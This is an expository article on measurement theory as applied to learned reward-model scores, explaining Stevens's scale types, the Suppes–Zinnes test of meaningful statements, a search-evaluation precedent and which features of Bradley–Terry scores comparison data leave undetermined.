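# Scale types and meaningful statements about learned reward scores

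## Reward scores and Stevens's types of scale

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their picks. Its scores then replace human judgment for the many responses that nobody has time to compare. People treat these scores like ordinary measurements. They subtract them, average them, divide one by another, and discard responses that score below a cut-off. But human choices do not determine every feature of the scores, so some of these operations give results that depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Measurement theory, which developed largely in psychology, addresses this problem in general. It distinguishes the features of a number that reflect the thing measured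 from those set by convention, such as where to put zero or how large to make one unit.

### What a reward model takes in and returns

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this training method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human choices and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a score instead of a next word. A small added layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Given a prompt x and a response y, the model outputs a score r(x, y), which can be any real number.

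The training material is comparison data, often called preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection of just over 40,000 samples. The team took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations, had two different language models respond to each, and showed both responses to three to five raters. A rater could call either response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declare neither valid, and had to justify the choice in a sentence or two. The team discarded every sample in which any rater had chosen "neither". For the rest, it kept the three labels that agreed most, converted them to numbers from −3 to 3, and rounded their average. It did not train the reward models on samples that came out at zero, a tie.

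Other collections are far larger and rely less on human labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs and trained on a curated 26 million of them, with language models doing most of the labelling under human guidance. Each record contains a conversation, the chosen response and the rejected one. They decided against rating each response on its own because they thought it impractical to have people and language models apply a shared standard. A comparison needs no such standard, because the rater only has to say which of two responses to the same prompt is better and never has to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a recipe.

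To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength s, and the probability that a judge prefers a to b is a's share of the two strengths:

P(a over b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b))

An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score, so that s = e^r, and the formula becomes

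P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability. The gap is the difference r(a) − r(b) for two responses to the same prompt. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the records. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) and most other work in the area use this loss.

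The formula and the loss contain only differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change any choice probability. A score of 3 is therefore not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that engineers who want to read a score as the chance that a response is correct need a further calibration step.

In the October 2024 model card for two of its reward models, the developer Skywork scores two answers to a children's arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1, and splits the rest equally among herself and her two siblings. One answer correctly gives 3 apples each, while the other leaves Jane out of the split. The larger reward model scores the correct answer 0.5625 and the wrong one −8.5. The smaller model scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both pairs of scores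 imply a probability of over 99.9% that a rater would pick the correct answer. Yet the two models give the same correct answer very different scores, and a reader can't tell from either score alone whether it is high.

### The types of scale

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before reward models existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. The committee debated for seven years and could not agree. Its test case was the sone scale of loudness, which the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to build. One member held that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add sensations.

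In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that the committee had been arguing about the word "measurement". He proposed defining it very broadly, as any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale. Numbers have an order, and their differences and ratios can be equal, but a scientist may rely on one of these properties only if some empirical operation on the objects corresponds to it. The operation also determines the scale's admissible transformations, which are the changes to the numbers that leave them an equally good representation of the data. For each scale, Stevens allowed only the statistics that survive all of its admissible transformations.

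The nominal scale is the most basic in Stevens's table. Its numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, so any one-to-one relabelling is allowed. The other three scales, ordinal, interval and ratio, matter for reward scores. Each successive scale keeps the requirements and permissible statistics of the one before it and adds its own.

| Scale | Empirical operation it requires | Admissible transformation | Statistics it adds |
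|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Telling which of two things is greater | Any strictly increasing function | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Telling whether two differences are equal | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Mean, standard deviation, correlation |
| Ratio | Telling whether two ratios are equal | x′ = ax, with a positive | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) |

Stevens's example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals. A scratch test shows only which of two minerals is harder, so any numbers in the right order work equally well. If three minerals are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the middle mineral's number is both the median and the mean. Squaring the numbers is admissible because it keeps their order, and it changes them to 1, 4 and 9. The middle mineral's number is still the median, but the mean is now about 4.7, which matches no mineral. The table therefore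 lists the median for ordinal scales but not the mean.

Stevens did not expect anyone to follow his rule against averaging ordinal scores very strictly. Most scales in psychology were ordinal, he wrote, and psychologists averaged them all the time, often with fruitful results. He thought banning the practice would serve no good purpose, but warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The averaging in HelpSteer3-Preference is a modern example. The numbering makes the step from "slightly better" to "better" equal to the step from "better" to "much better", and makes the step from slightly preferring one response to slightly preferring the other twice as large. Raters may use the labels in roughly that way, but the labels alone do not establish it.

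Temperature in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit is the standard example of an interval scale, and calendar dates are another. Equal expansions in volume mark off equal intervals of temperature, but the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Take 10, 20 and 25 °C, which are 50, 68 and 77 °F. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so Stevens called it meaningless to say that one such temperature is double another. The ratio between differences, however, is the same on both scales. The step from the first temperature to the second is twice the step from the second to the third in both Celsius (10 against 5) and Fahrenheit (18 against 9).

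Length is measured on a ratio scale. Converting inches to feet multiplies every length by the same constant, and zero length is zero in any unit, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet. Durations are also on a ratio scale, so one period can be twice as long as another. Dates are not, because the ratio between two year numbers, such as 2000 and 1000, changes if the calendar starts from a different year.

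Stevens ended with a practical test for classifying a scale, which was to ask what one can do to the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score changes no gap and no predicted choice, so the scores are not on a ratio scale. Squaring them does change the predictions (scores of 3 and 2 become 9 and 4, and the gap grows from 1 to 5), so they carry more than an order. They do not quite fit the interval scale either, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes their unit. Stevens assumed that one can multiply the values of any scale by a constant, since this only changes the unit, but doubling every Bradley–Terry score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scored option from 73% to 88%.

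*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963), a handbook chapter that made Stevens's ideas more formal, defines the category missing from Stevens's types, the difference scale. Its only admissible transformation is the addition of a constant, x′ = x + b, so the unit is fixed and the zero is arbitrary. Suppes and Zinnes credit the name to the philosopher Donald Davidson. Clock time across time zones is an example, since clocks in London and New York show different hours but a flight takes the same number of hours by either clock.

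They also define an absolute scale, which allows no change at all. Their example is counting, since a count of seven people in a room involves no choice of unit or zero. Stevens had classed counting as a ratio scale, which seems less natural. Probability is absolute in the same sense, because if you double 73%, the number no longer describes the same chance.

The Bradley–Terry model involves three of these scales. Suppes and Zinnes show that the strengths s are on a ratio scale, since multiplying them all by the same number leaves every share unchanged. A reward model outputs the logarithms of the strengths, which are on a difference scale because multiplying a strength by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm. The frequencies with which raters choose one item over another are on an absolute scale.

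So the same choices support numbers of different scale types, depending on the formula that connects the numbers to the choices. Suppes and Zinnes examine six such formulas for Bradley–Terry data and conclude that only convenience can decide among them, though they see little sense in a formula with an extra parameter that has no psychological interpretation. The scores alone therefore don't determine the scale type. The numbers 3, 2 and 0 could come from any of the scales above, and to tell which, one has to know what data they represent and by what rule.

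### A worked example

Suppes and Zinnes had in mind a single set of items, any two of which a judge might compare. A reward model scores responses to many prompts, but its raters compare only responses to the same prompt. An example with two prompts shows the difference this makes. Prompt P has three responses, a, b and c, and prompt Q has two, d and e. One reward model gives the scores in the third column below. A second model gives the same scores for Q but scores every response to P 5 points lower.

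| Prompt | Response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | a | 3 | −2 |
| P | b | 2 | −3 |
| P | c | 0 | −5 |
| Q | d | 1 | 1 |
| Q | e | −1 | −1 |

The gap between a and b is 3 − 2 = 1 in the first model and −2 − (−3) = 1 in the second, so both predict that a rater will prefer a to b 73% of the time. The gap between b and c and the gap between d and e are both 2 in each model, which gives 88% for each pair. The two models have the same loss on any comparison data, because each record pairs two responses to the same prompt and the 5 points cancel. The data therefore give a developer no reason to prefer either model.

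The scores are still different numbers, and a developer with only one of the two models would naturally have questions about them. Someone choosing the best responses to train on might ask whether a is better than d. Someone reading the first column might ask whether a, at 3, is 1.5 times as good as b, at 2. Someone whose rule is to discard every response that scores below zero might ask whether c fails.

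## How to test whether a statement is meaningful

The two reward models in the example lead to different answers to all three questions, although no comparison between responses to the same prompt could give a reason to prefer one model. For example, a is better than d under the first model but worse under the second. Measurement theorists call a claim such as "a is better than d" meaningless, in the technical sense that its truth depends on which of several equally good sets of numbers we use. Checking for this usually takes a line or two of algebra. Deciding what follows from the result is harder, and psychologists and statisticians have argued about it for decades.

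### How data fix a set of numbers

The test comes from the representational view of measurement, which holds that numbers measure a property of objects when relations between the numbers mirror relations between the objects. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains this with rigid rods. If two rods lie side by side with their left ends level, anyone can see which one reaches further. Numbers mirror that comparison if the longer rod always gets the larger number, and many assignments of numbers do this.

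Two rods can also be laid end to end to match a longer rod, and the numbers represent this if the longer rod's number is the sum of the other two. This requirement rules out most of the assignments. Squared lengths, for example, still put the rods in the right order, but two rods of length 1 laid end to end would get the number 4 instead of 1 + 1. Only multiplying by a positive constant, as when changing inches to centimetres, preserves both the order and the sums.

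Measurement theorists try to prove two theorems about each kind of scale. A representation theorem states the conditions that objects must satisfy for an assignment of numbers to represent them. A uniqueness theorem states how two such assignments can differ, which identifies the admissible transformations. For length, the mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that two assignments can differ only by a positive factor.

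The Bradley–Terry model fits the same pattern. Its main condition is that odds multiply, so if raters prefer a to b by 3 to 1 and b to c by 2 to 1, they must prefer a to c by 6 to 1. When their choices break this rule, no set of scores reproduces the choice frequencies exactly, so the trained scores only approximate them.

### The definition

The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave the test its modern form in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959). He required that a meaningful statement keep the same truth value under the appropriate transformations of the quantities in it, such as a change of unit. In his example, the claim that the sun's mass is greater than a million fails the test because its truth depends on the unit, whereas the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth in every unit. Newton had already avoided units in much of the *Principia* by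 stating laws as proportions.

Suppes and Zinnes turned the requirement into a full definition in their 1963 handbook chapter. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity is constant under all admissible transformations of the scales it uses. "Stendhal weighed 150" is not meaningful, since it may be true in pounds and false in kilograms, but "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" is. As Stevens had noted, a statement about the ratio of two Celsius temperatures is not meaningful.

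The sentence about the sun becomes meaningful if we add a unit. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million kilograms" compares the sun's mass with a standard mass, so it amounts to a statement about a ratio.

A meaningful statement can be false. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021), a paper on how to evaluate search engines, gives the example that a mouse weighs more than an elephant. This statement is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. A meaningful statement can also be useless, such as "a rod is as long as itself", which is true in any unit. Setting a thermostat to 20, on the other hand, depends on the scale but is useful as long as the person and the thermostat use the same one.

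Statistical significance does not make a statement meaningful, as another example from Ferrante and colleagues can show. European rules sort sparkling wine into ordered classes by sugar content. Suppose one winery makes five bottles with the class numbers 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and another makes five with 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. The first winery has the higher average, 14.6 against 14.2. If the numbers express only the order of the classes, we may square them, and then the second winery has the higher average, 534.2 against 305.8. The first winery has the higher median either way. If both wineries made many thousands of bottles in the same proportions, a test would find a significant difference in average sweetness with either numbering, but in opposite directions. A larger sample removes doubt about chance, but the result still depends on which numbers are used.

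### Applying the test

Applying the definition starts with naming the data and the rule that connects the numbers to them. In the example, responses a, b and c have scores of 3, 2 and 0, so the gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b. If the data were only a ranking of the three responses, this statement about the gaps would be meaningless. Squaring the scores gives 9, 4 and 0, which keeps the ranking, but the gap between b and c is now 4 and the gap between a and b is 5. If the data are choice frequencies and the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, squaring is not admissible.

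Next, one works out the admissible transformations and rewrites the statement with each number replaced by its transformed value. In a meaningful statement the arbitrary constants drop out. Take the claim that the mean temperature is lower in Paris than in Rome. On an interval scale every reading x becomes αx + β, with α positive, so each city's mean changes in the same way, and

α·mean(Paris) + β < α·mean(Rome) + β exactly when mean(Paris) < mean(Rome).

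This proves the claim meaningful for every set of readings and every choice of degrees.

One counterexample is enough to prove that a statement is not meaningful. Suppes imagines a psychologist who can rank people by intelligence and has a test whose scores also give only an order. The psychologist proposes that the person with the lower ratio of test score to age is less intelligent. In one possible case, a 7-year-old scores 3, a 12-year-old scores 7, and the younger child is at least as intelligent. The younger child has the lower ratio (0.43 against 0.58), so the pair refutes the hypothesis. But any increasing function may be applied to the scores, including one that changes 3 to 6 and leaves 7 unchanged. The younger child's ratio is then 0.86, the higher of the two, and the pair no longer refutes the hypothesis.

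A statement can stay true under a few transformations and still not be meaningful. Ferrante and colleagues take five temperatures from Paris and five from Rome and compare their geometric means (the fifth root of the product of the five readings). In Celsius, Paris has the higher mean, 5.40 against 5.27. Doubling every reading keeps Paris ahead, but converting to Fahrenheit, which also moves the zero, puts Rome ahead, 48.17 against 46.74.

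The result also depends on which numbers have to change together. All the temperatures had to change at once because they were on the same scale. The psychologist's test scores could change while the ages stayed the same because the two are on separate scales. When a statement combines numbers from several scales that can change independently, there are more ways to reverse its truth value.

### Weak points in the definition

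When Suppes proposed this definition, he pointed out that it has a logical flaw. "The mass of this object is 4" and "The mass of this object is not 4" are both meaningless, but joining them with "or" gives a statement that is true in every unit and therefore meaningful under the definition.

One repair, requiring every elementary part of a statement to pass the test by itself, allows true, meaningful statements to have meaningless consequences. For example, every number greater than 2 is greater than 1, so if an object's mass is greater than 2, its mass is greater than 1. Both parts of that conclusion depend on the unit. Suppes proved that the original definition has a similar defect. The paper's solution is a logic with three values, true, false and meaningless, in which any statement with a meaningless part is itself meaningless and every line of a proof must be meaningful. The sentence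 about the mass being 4 or not 4 is unlikely to mislead anyone. The practical lesson is to test the parts of a compound claim as well as the whole.

Which transformations count is also open to dispute. *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, which discusses the work of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, argues that one must consider both automorphisms, which map a structure onto the whole of itself, and endomorphisms, which may map it onto only a part. Suppose a scale consists of all the integers and the data fix only their order. The only order-preserving maps of the integers onto all of themselves are shifts, such as adding 3, which leave every difference unchanged. Doubling also preserves the order, but it reaches only the even numbers and changes the differences. If only shifts were allowed, differences would therefore count as meaningful even though the scale records only order.

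More fundamentally, Luce and Louis Narens, who both did much to develop the theory, admitted that the use of invariance as the criterion lacks a full justification. Narens later wrote a book on the question, *Theories of Meaningfulness*. He starts from the subject matter that a part of science is meant to describe, and counts an assertion as meaningful if it belongs to that subject matter.

The criterion gives much stronger grounds for rejecting a claim than for accepting one. If a claim changes from true to false when somebody switches between equally good sets of numbers, it's hard to see how it could be a claim about the objects. But even if a claim survives the switch, the numbers may measure something other than what their users suppose. For example, a reward model might predict raters' choices well because raters like long answers, and claims about the gaps between its scores would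 still pass the test.

### The dispute over statistics

Stevens's lists of permissible statistics started a long argument in the field. Textbook authors adopted the restrictions quickly. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, describe charts, often inside the back cover, where readers could look up the right test for each scale type. Some statistical software would not even run an analysis that the declared scale type did not permit. Stevens himself was less strict, and wrote in 1951 that averaging ordinal scores had "a kind of pragmatic sanction".

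The best-known attack is a story that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953. A professor sells football numbers to students from a machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. The professor consults a statistician, who averages the numbers and tests whether they could be so low by chance. When the professor objects that football numbers are only labels, the statistician replies that the numbers "don't remember where they came from".

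Velleman and Wilkinson collect several other objections. Researchers who follow Stevens's types strictly must often reduce their data to ranks, which throws information away. Some ordinary data fit none of the types. Percentages, for instance, have fixed limits at both ends, so one cannot shift or stretch them. The statistician John Tukey thought the approach dangerous because it treated every scale that was not perfectly interval as merely ordinal, even though all knowledge involves some approximation. Velleman and Wilkinson's own main argument is that the restrictions do not work, because researchers have often learned something by using forbidden statistics.

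They also quote Louis Guttman, another critic, who wrote that "Permission is not required in data analysis." Guttman argued that a researcher needs a loss function to minimize, and that the choice of loss determines how to treat the numbers. This is good advice, but it doesn't solve the problem for reward models, because minimizing their usual loss leaves some features of the scores undetermined.

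Hand traces much of the quarrel to two theories of measurement with different aims. The representational theory aims to model relations between objects. In the operational theory, the measuring procedure defines the quantity, and the aim is to predict something. Hand compares this aim to driving a car well without knowing how it works. Because the two theories usually apply in different fields, their conflicts seldom cause trouble in practice.

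A reward model can be used to predict which responses raters will choose or to make claims about the responses themselves. Checking how often the model gives the higher score to the response that raters chose tests its predictions, and the result doesn't depend on where the zero of the scores is. But saying that one response is 1.5 times as good as another is a claim about the responses, and whoever makes it has to show that the ratio doesn't come from the choice of scale.

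The most convincing answer to the critics restricts the hypotheses that researchers should test, rather than the tests they may use. In 1965 Adams, Fagot and Robinson argued that no statistical operation is appropriate or inappropriate in itself, and that appropriateness depends on the statement based on the operation. Ferrante and colleagues quote a later version by Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, who held that a test's validity depends on the population and the sampling, not on the scale. They added that a researcher who wants to learn something basic about the population should test only meaningful hypotheses. On this view, the winemakers may average their class numbers, but they cannot conclude from the averages that one winery makes sweeter wine.

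This answer still requires a decision about which transformations are admissible, and the standard scale types can be a poor guide. The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi argued in 2021 that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, because researchers often know more than the order of the values without knowing that the steps are equal. Suppose three raters call one response "slightly better", "much better" and "much better" than its rival, and three others all call another response "better". If the steps between labels are equal, the first response has the higher average. If only the order of the labels counts, this result is meaningless, because it reverses when the step from "slightly better" to "better" is more than twice as large as the step from "better" to "much better". A researcher with good reason to rule out such uneven steps can accept the result. The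 test is the same as before, but with a smaller set of transformations.

### A precedent from search engines

The closest precedent for reward scores is a recent argument among researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search. They evaluate a search engine by running a set of queries, called topics, and having people judge which of the returned documents are relevant. A measure then turns each list of results into a number, and researchers compare systems by their average over the topics.

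One such measure is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. A list scores 1 if that document comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and 0 if it never appears. Dropping from first place to second therefore lowers the score as much as dropping from second place to not appearing at all, and for this reason Norbert Fuhr urged researchers in 2017 not to average reciprocal ranks. Ferrante and colleagues give an example in which system A ranks the first relevant document first on one topic and fourth on another, while system B ranks it second on both. A has the better average reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5), even though B has the better average position (2 against 2.5).

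To find out how much this matters, they replaced the scores with equally spaced ones. For a given length of list, they generated every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant documents, sorted the patterns by the measure, and ranked the distinct values, starting from 1 for the lowest. They re-analysed three collections of results from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each had 50 topics and between 72 and 129 systems. The table shows the results of one standard test (one-way analysis of variance) on lists of 30 documents from a collection with 75 systems, which make 2,775 pairs. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. Discounted cumulative gain counts the relevant documents but gives less credit to those further down the list.

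| Measure | Significantly different pairs, original scores | Pairs no longer significant | Pairs newly significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 454 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted cumulative gain | 495 | 113 | 3 |
| Reciprocal rank | 285 | 203 | 2 |
| Recall | 69 | 0 | 385 |

Precision did not change, because its values were already equally spaced. Reciprocal rank lost most of its significant differences. Across all collections, measures and tests, the number of changed decisions averaged about 25% of the number of originally significant pairs, plus or minus 11 percentage points. Tests that use only the order of the scores gave the same results as before for measures that do not depend on the number of relevant documents.

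The experiment shows that many published comparisons depend on the choice of numbers, but not that the new numbers are the right ones. The 25% is not an error rate, because nobody knows which systems really differ. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this and speak only of tendencies towards fewer false positives or fewer missed differences. Equal spacing is also an assumption. If the data fix only the order of the lists, ranks are one of many admissible numberings.

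*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) defends the existing measures with an example about professors' pay. A university has four ranks of professor, which form an ordinal scale, and pays them $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. Ten professors cost $8,250 a week, an average of $825 each. The provost who calculates this average does not care that the ranks are ordinal or that the pay steps are unequal, because the university really pays those amounts. Moffat then imagines a company whose research shows that users would pay 1 cent for a list whose first relevant document is in first place, half a cent if it is in second, a third of a cent if it is in third, and so on. These values are reciprocal ranks, and their average is the expected income per query. Equally spaced values, by contrast, would imply that moving the first relevant document from place 99 to place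 100 hurts a user as much as moving it from first to second.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, reject this. They object that Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense of sensible or credible, rather than its technical sense, which concerns the invariance of a statement. They argue that a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not determine their scale type, and that an interval scale needs equally spaced steps, which the salaries lack. Moffat had also cited Lord's football numbers, and they respond with an analysis by Scholten and Borsboom (2009), who found that the statistician in the story was really asking whether somebody had tampered with the machine. The averages measured the machine's bias, which is on an interval scale, so the story is consistent with Stevens's rules.

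Moffat's argument about spacing is stronger. The theory requires that the property itself can be divided into equal steps, and money can be, whatever salaries a university pays. Similarly, Celsius is still an interval scale when a week's readings are unevenly spaced, such as 10, 20 and 25 degrees. But Moffat's defence of reciprocal rank depends on evidence about what users value, and that evidence comes from an imaginary company's imaginary research. Without real evidence, Ferrante and colleagues are right to ask whether a conclusion would still hold with a different choice of numbers. The exchange did not settle the matter, and *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) argued for reciprocal rank again.

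The same test applies to a reward score. The Bradley–Terry formula relates the difference between two responses' scores to how often raters prefer one response to the other, which is a fact outside the model. Anyone who claims that a score of zero is meaningful would need to name a fact outside the model that zero corresponds to.

Recall has a further problem, separate from whether its steps are equal. Finding a relevant document adds 1 to recall if the topic has only one, but a third if it has three, so the unit changes from topic to topic. When all the lists have the same length, precision and recall put systems in the same order on any single topic. But when Ferrante and colleagues averaged each measure over the topics of one TREC collection, the correlation between the two orders was 0.86, where 1 would mean identical orders. Averages in Celsius and Fahrenheit always give the same order,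 because the same conversion applies to every reading.

Moffat sees no difficulty in combining scores from different topics, since every measure takes its values from the same line of positive numbers, but advises against recall-based measures because users cannot know how many relevant documents exist. Ferrante and colleagues reply that averaging recall-based scores from different topics is like mixing lengths with masses. Reward scores can shift in a similar way from prompt to prompt, but the zero moves instead of the unit, as it does for P between the two models in the example.

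## What comparison data leaves undetermined

When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts. How much of the scores is left undetermined depends on the data and on the assumptions about how raters choose. Five families of admissible transformations cover the usual cases. Each family contains the one before it, so it leaves fewer meaningful statements about the scores.

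The two-prompt example can illustrate all five. In the first model, responses a, b and c to prompt P score 3, 2 and 0, and responses d and e to prompt Q score 1 and −1.

### Five families of transformations

The smallest family requires comparisons between prompts. Suppose raters see answer a with prompt P and answer d with prompt Q, and say which answers its own prompt better. If they pick a 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula requires a to score 2 points more than d, as it does in the first model. The second model, which lowers all of P's scores by 5, puts a 3 points below d and predicts that raters will pick a only 5% of the time, so the new comparisons rule it out. The only change they still allow is adding the same constant to every score for every prompt.

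Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry model does not require the two responses to share a prompt. They prove, under a broad class of assumptions about quality, that responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes it easier to pick the better one. But their experiments used existing reward models in place of human raters, so the labels for these pairs reflected whatever offsets those models already had. People may find such pairs much harder to compare.

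Most preference data contains no such pairs. Each prompt x then has its own prompt offset c(x), and the scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) fit the data exactly as well as r(x, y). The proof takes two lines:

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = [r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) − r(x, b) implies r′(x, a) − r(x, a) = r′(x, b) − r(x, b)

The first line shows that offsets don't change the gaps, so they don't change the predicted choices. The second shows that any other change in the scores would change some predicted choice. Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, two models that predict the same choices must have the same gaps. The score therefore changes by the same amount from one model to the other for every response to x, so the change can depend only on the prompt.

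This second family assumes that choice frequencies measure differences in quality, that the logistic function correctly converts one into the other, and that the amount of noise in the choices is known. In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) divide the gap between scores by an explicit noise level, and point out that multiplying all scores and the noise level by the same number changes no choice probability. For example, qualities of 6, 4 and 0 with a noise level of 2 give the same choice probabilities as qualities of 3, 2 and 0 with a noise level of 1.

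The usual formula sets the noise level to 1, so a gap of one point means a 73% preference by definition. This convention doesn't affect predicted choices. But if the scores are meant to measure how good the responses are, regardless of how careful the raters were, the unit is unknown, and the third family allows αr(x, y) + c(x), with one positive number α for all prompts.

Even assuming the same noise level for every prompt is a strong assumption, since raters may agree more about arithmetic than about poems. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt its own noise level. Choices then determine only the reward gap between two responses divided by the prompt's noise level. This yields the fourth family, α(x)r(x, y) + c(x), in which both the zero and the unit depend on the prompt.

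Raters may split almost evenly between two responses because the responses are about equally good, or because one is fluent but subtly misleading and few raters notice. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that choice frequencies alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Raters' labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", can supply the missing unit under some conditions, which Khorasani and colleagues work out. In their model, each label corresponds to a known margin in reward points, which is subtracted from the gap between the two responses' scores before dividing by the noise level. Suppose a pair with a margin of 1 gives (gap − 1)/noise = 1, and the same pair with a margin of 3 gives (gap − 3)/noise = 0. The gap must then be 3 and the noise level 2. A single comparison cannot fix the unit because it provides one equation for two unknowns. Several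 comparisons also fail if each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared, because subtracting each response's number from its score then removes the margins from the equations.

The theorem has limited use in practice because it treats the results of these divisions as known, whereas developers see only the labels. Khorasani and colleagues also have just one compared pair for most prompts in their training data, so they estimate the noise level from features of the prompt, using a small network whose output they restrict to between ½ and 2.

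The fifth family drops the Bradley–Terry formula and keeps only the order of the responses to each prompt. It assumes only that raters choose the better response more than half the time. One reason to drop the formula is that others are plausible. If the noise is normal instead of logistic, preferences of 73% and 88% correspond to gaps of 0.62 and 1.18, so the second gap is 1.9 times the first instead of twice. The admissible transformations are now all strictly increasing functions, and each prompt can have a different one, h_x. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, because developers use it to find the best responses. However, they apply one increasing function to all prompts, which also preserves the order of responses to different prompts, and comparisons within prompts cannot guarantee that order.

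| Family | Admissible transformation | Assumption | Resulting scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + c | Bradley–Terry choices, with comparisons that link the prompts | One difference scale |
| 2 | r + c(x) | Bradley–Terry choices, with comparisons only within prompts | A difference scale for each prompt |
| 3 | αr + c(x), α positive | As in family 2, but with an unknown noise level common to all prompts | An interval scale for each prompt, with a shared unit |
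| 4 | α(x)r + c(x), α(x) positive | As in family 2, but with an unknown noise level for each prompt | An interval scale for each prompt |
| 5 | h_x(r), strictly increasing | Raters usually choose the better response | An ordinal scale for each prompt |

A statement that holds under every transformation in one family also holds under every transformation in a smaller family inside it, but it may fail under some transformation in a larger family. Each step down the table therefore rules out some statements. The next table gives an example for each step, with a transformation that makes the statement false.

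| Statement about the example | Meaningful in families | Transformation that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| a scores higher than d | 1 | Subtract 5 from P's scores (−2 against 1) |
| The gap between a and b is 1 | 1 and 2 | Double every score (the gap becomes 2) |
| The gap between b and c equals the gap between d and e | 1 to 3 | Double only Q's scores (2 against 4) |
| The gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b | 1 to 4 | Square P's scores (4 against 5) |
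| a scores higher than b | 1 to 5 | None |

Some statements are not meaningful in any of the five families. Subtracting 1 from every score is admissible even in the first family, but it changes a's score from 1.5 times b's to twice b's and moves c from zero to below zero. Comparisons between prompts would therefore settle whether a is better than d, but not whether a is 1.5 times as good as b or whether c should pass a cut-off at zero.

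### Ratios of strengths

Ratios of Bradley and Terry's original strengths, s = e^r, are meaningful. Adding c to every score multiplies every strength by e^c, which can be any positive number, so the strengths are on a ratio scale exactly when the scores are on a difference scale.

In the first model, a has a strength of 20.1 and b has a strength of 7.4, so a is 2.7 times as strong as b. In the second model, the strengths are 0.135 and 0.050, and the ratio is again 2.7. This ratio is the odds that a rater will choose a over b (73% against 27%), so a developer who wants to state a ratio can report odds of 2.7 to 1.

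With comparisons only within prompts, each prompt has its own arbitrary factor e^(c(x)). The strength of a is 7.4 times that of d in the first model but a twentieth of it in the second. If the unit is also unknown, the scores can be multiplied by any positive α, which raises the strengths to the power α. Doubling the scores turns the ratio of 2.7 between a and b into 7.4. The observed odds remain 2.7 to 1, so they no longer equal the ratio of the strengths.

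### Which responses the comparisons connect

A set of comparisons forms a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between every two responses that raters compared. Once one response has a score, the gaps along the lines determine the scores of all other responses in the same connected set, but not of responses outside it. Each connected set therefore has its own free constant, and the prompt offset is a special case of this. If N responses form K connected sets, the comparisons fix N − K independent gaps and leave K constants open.

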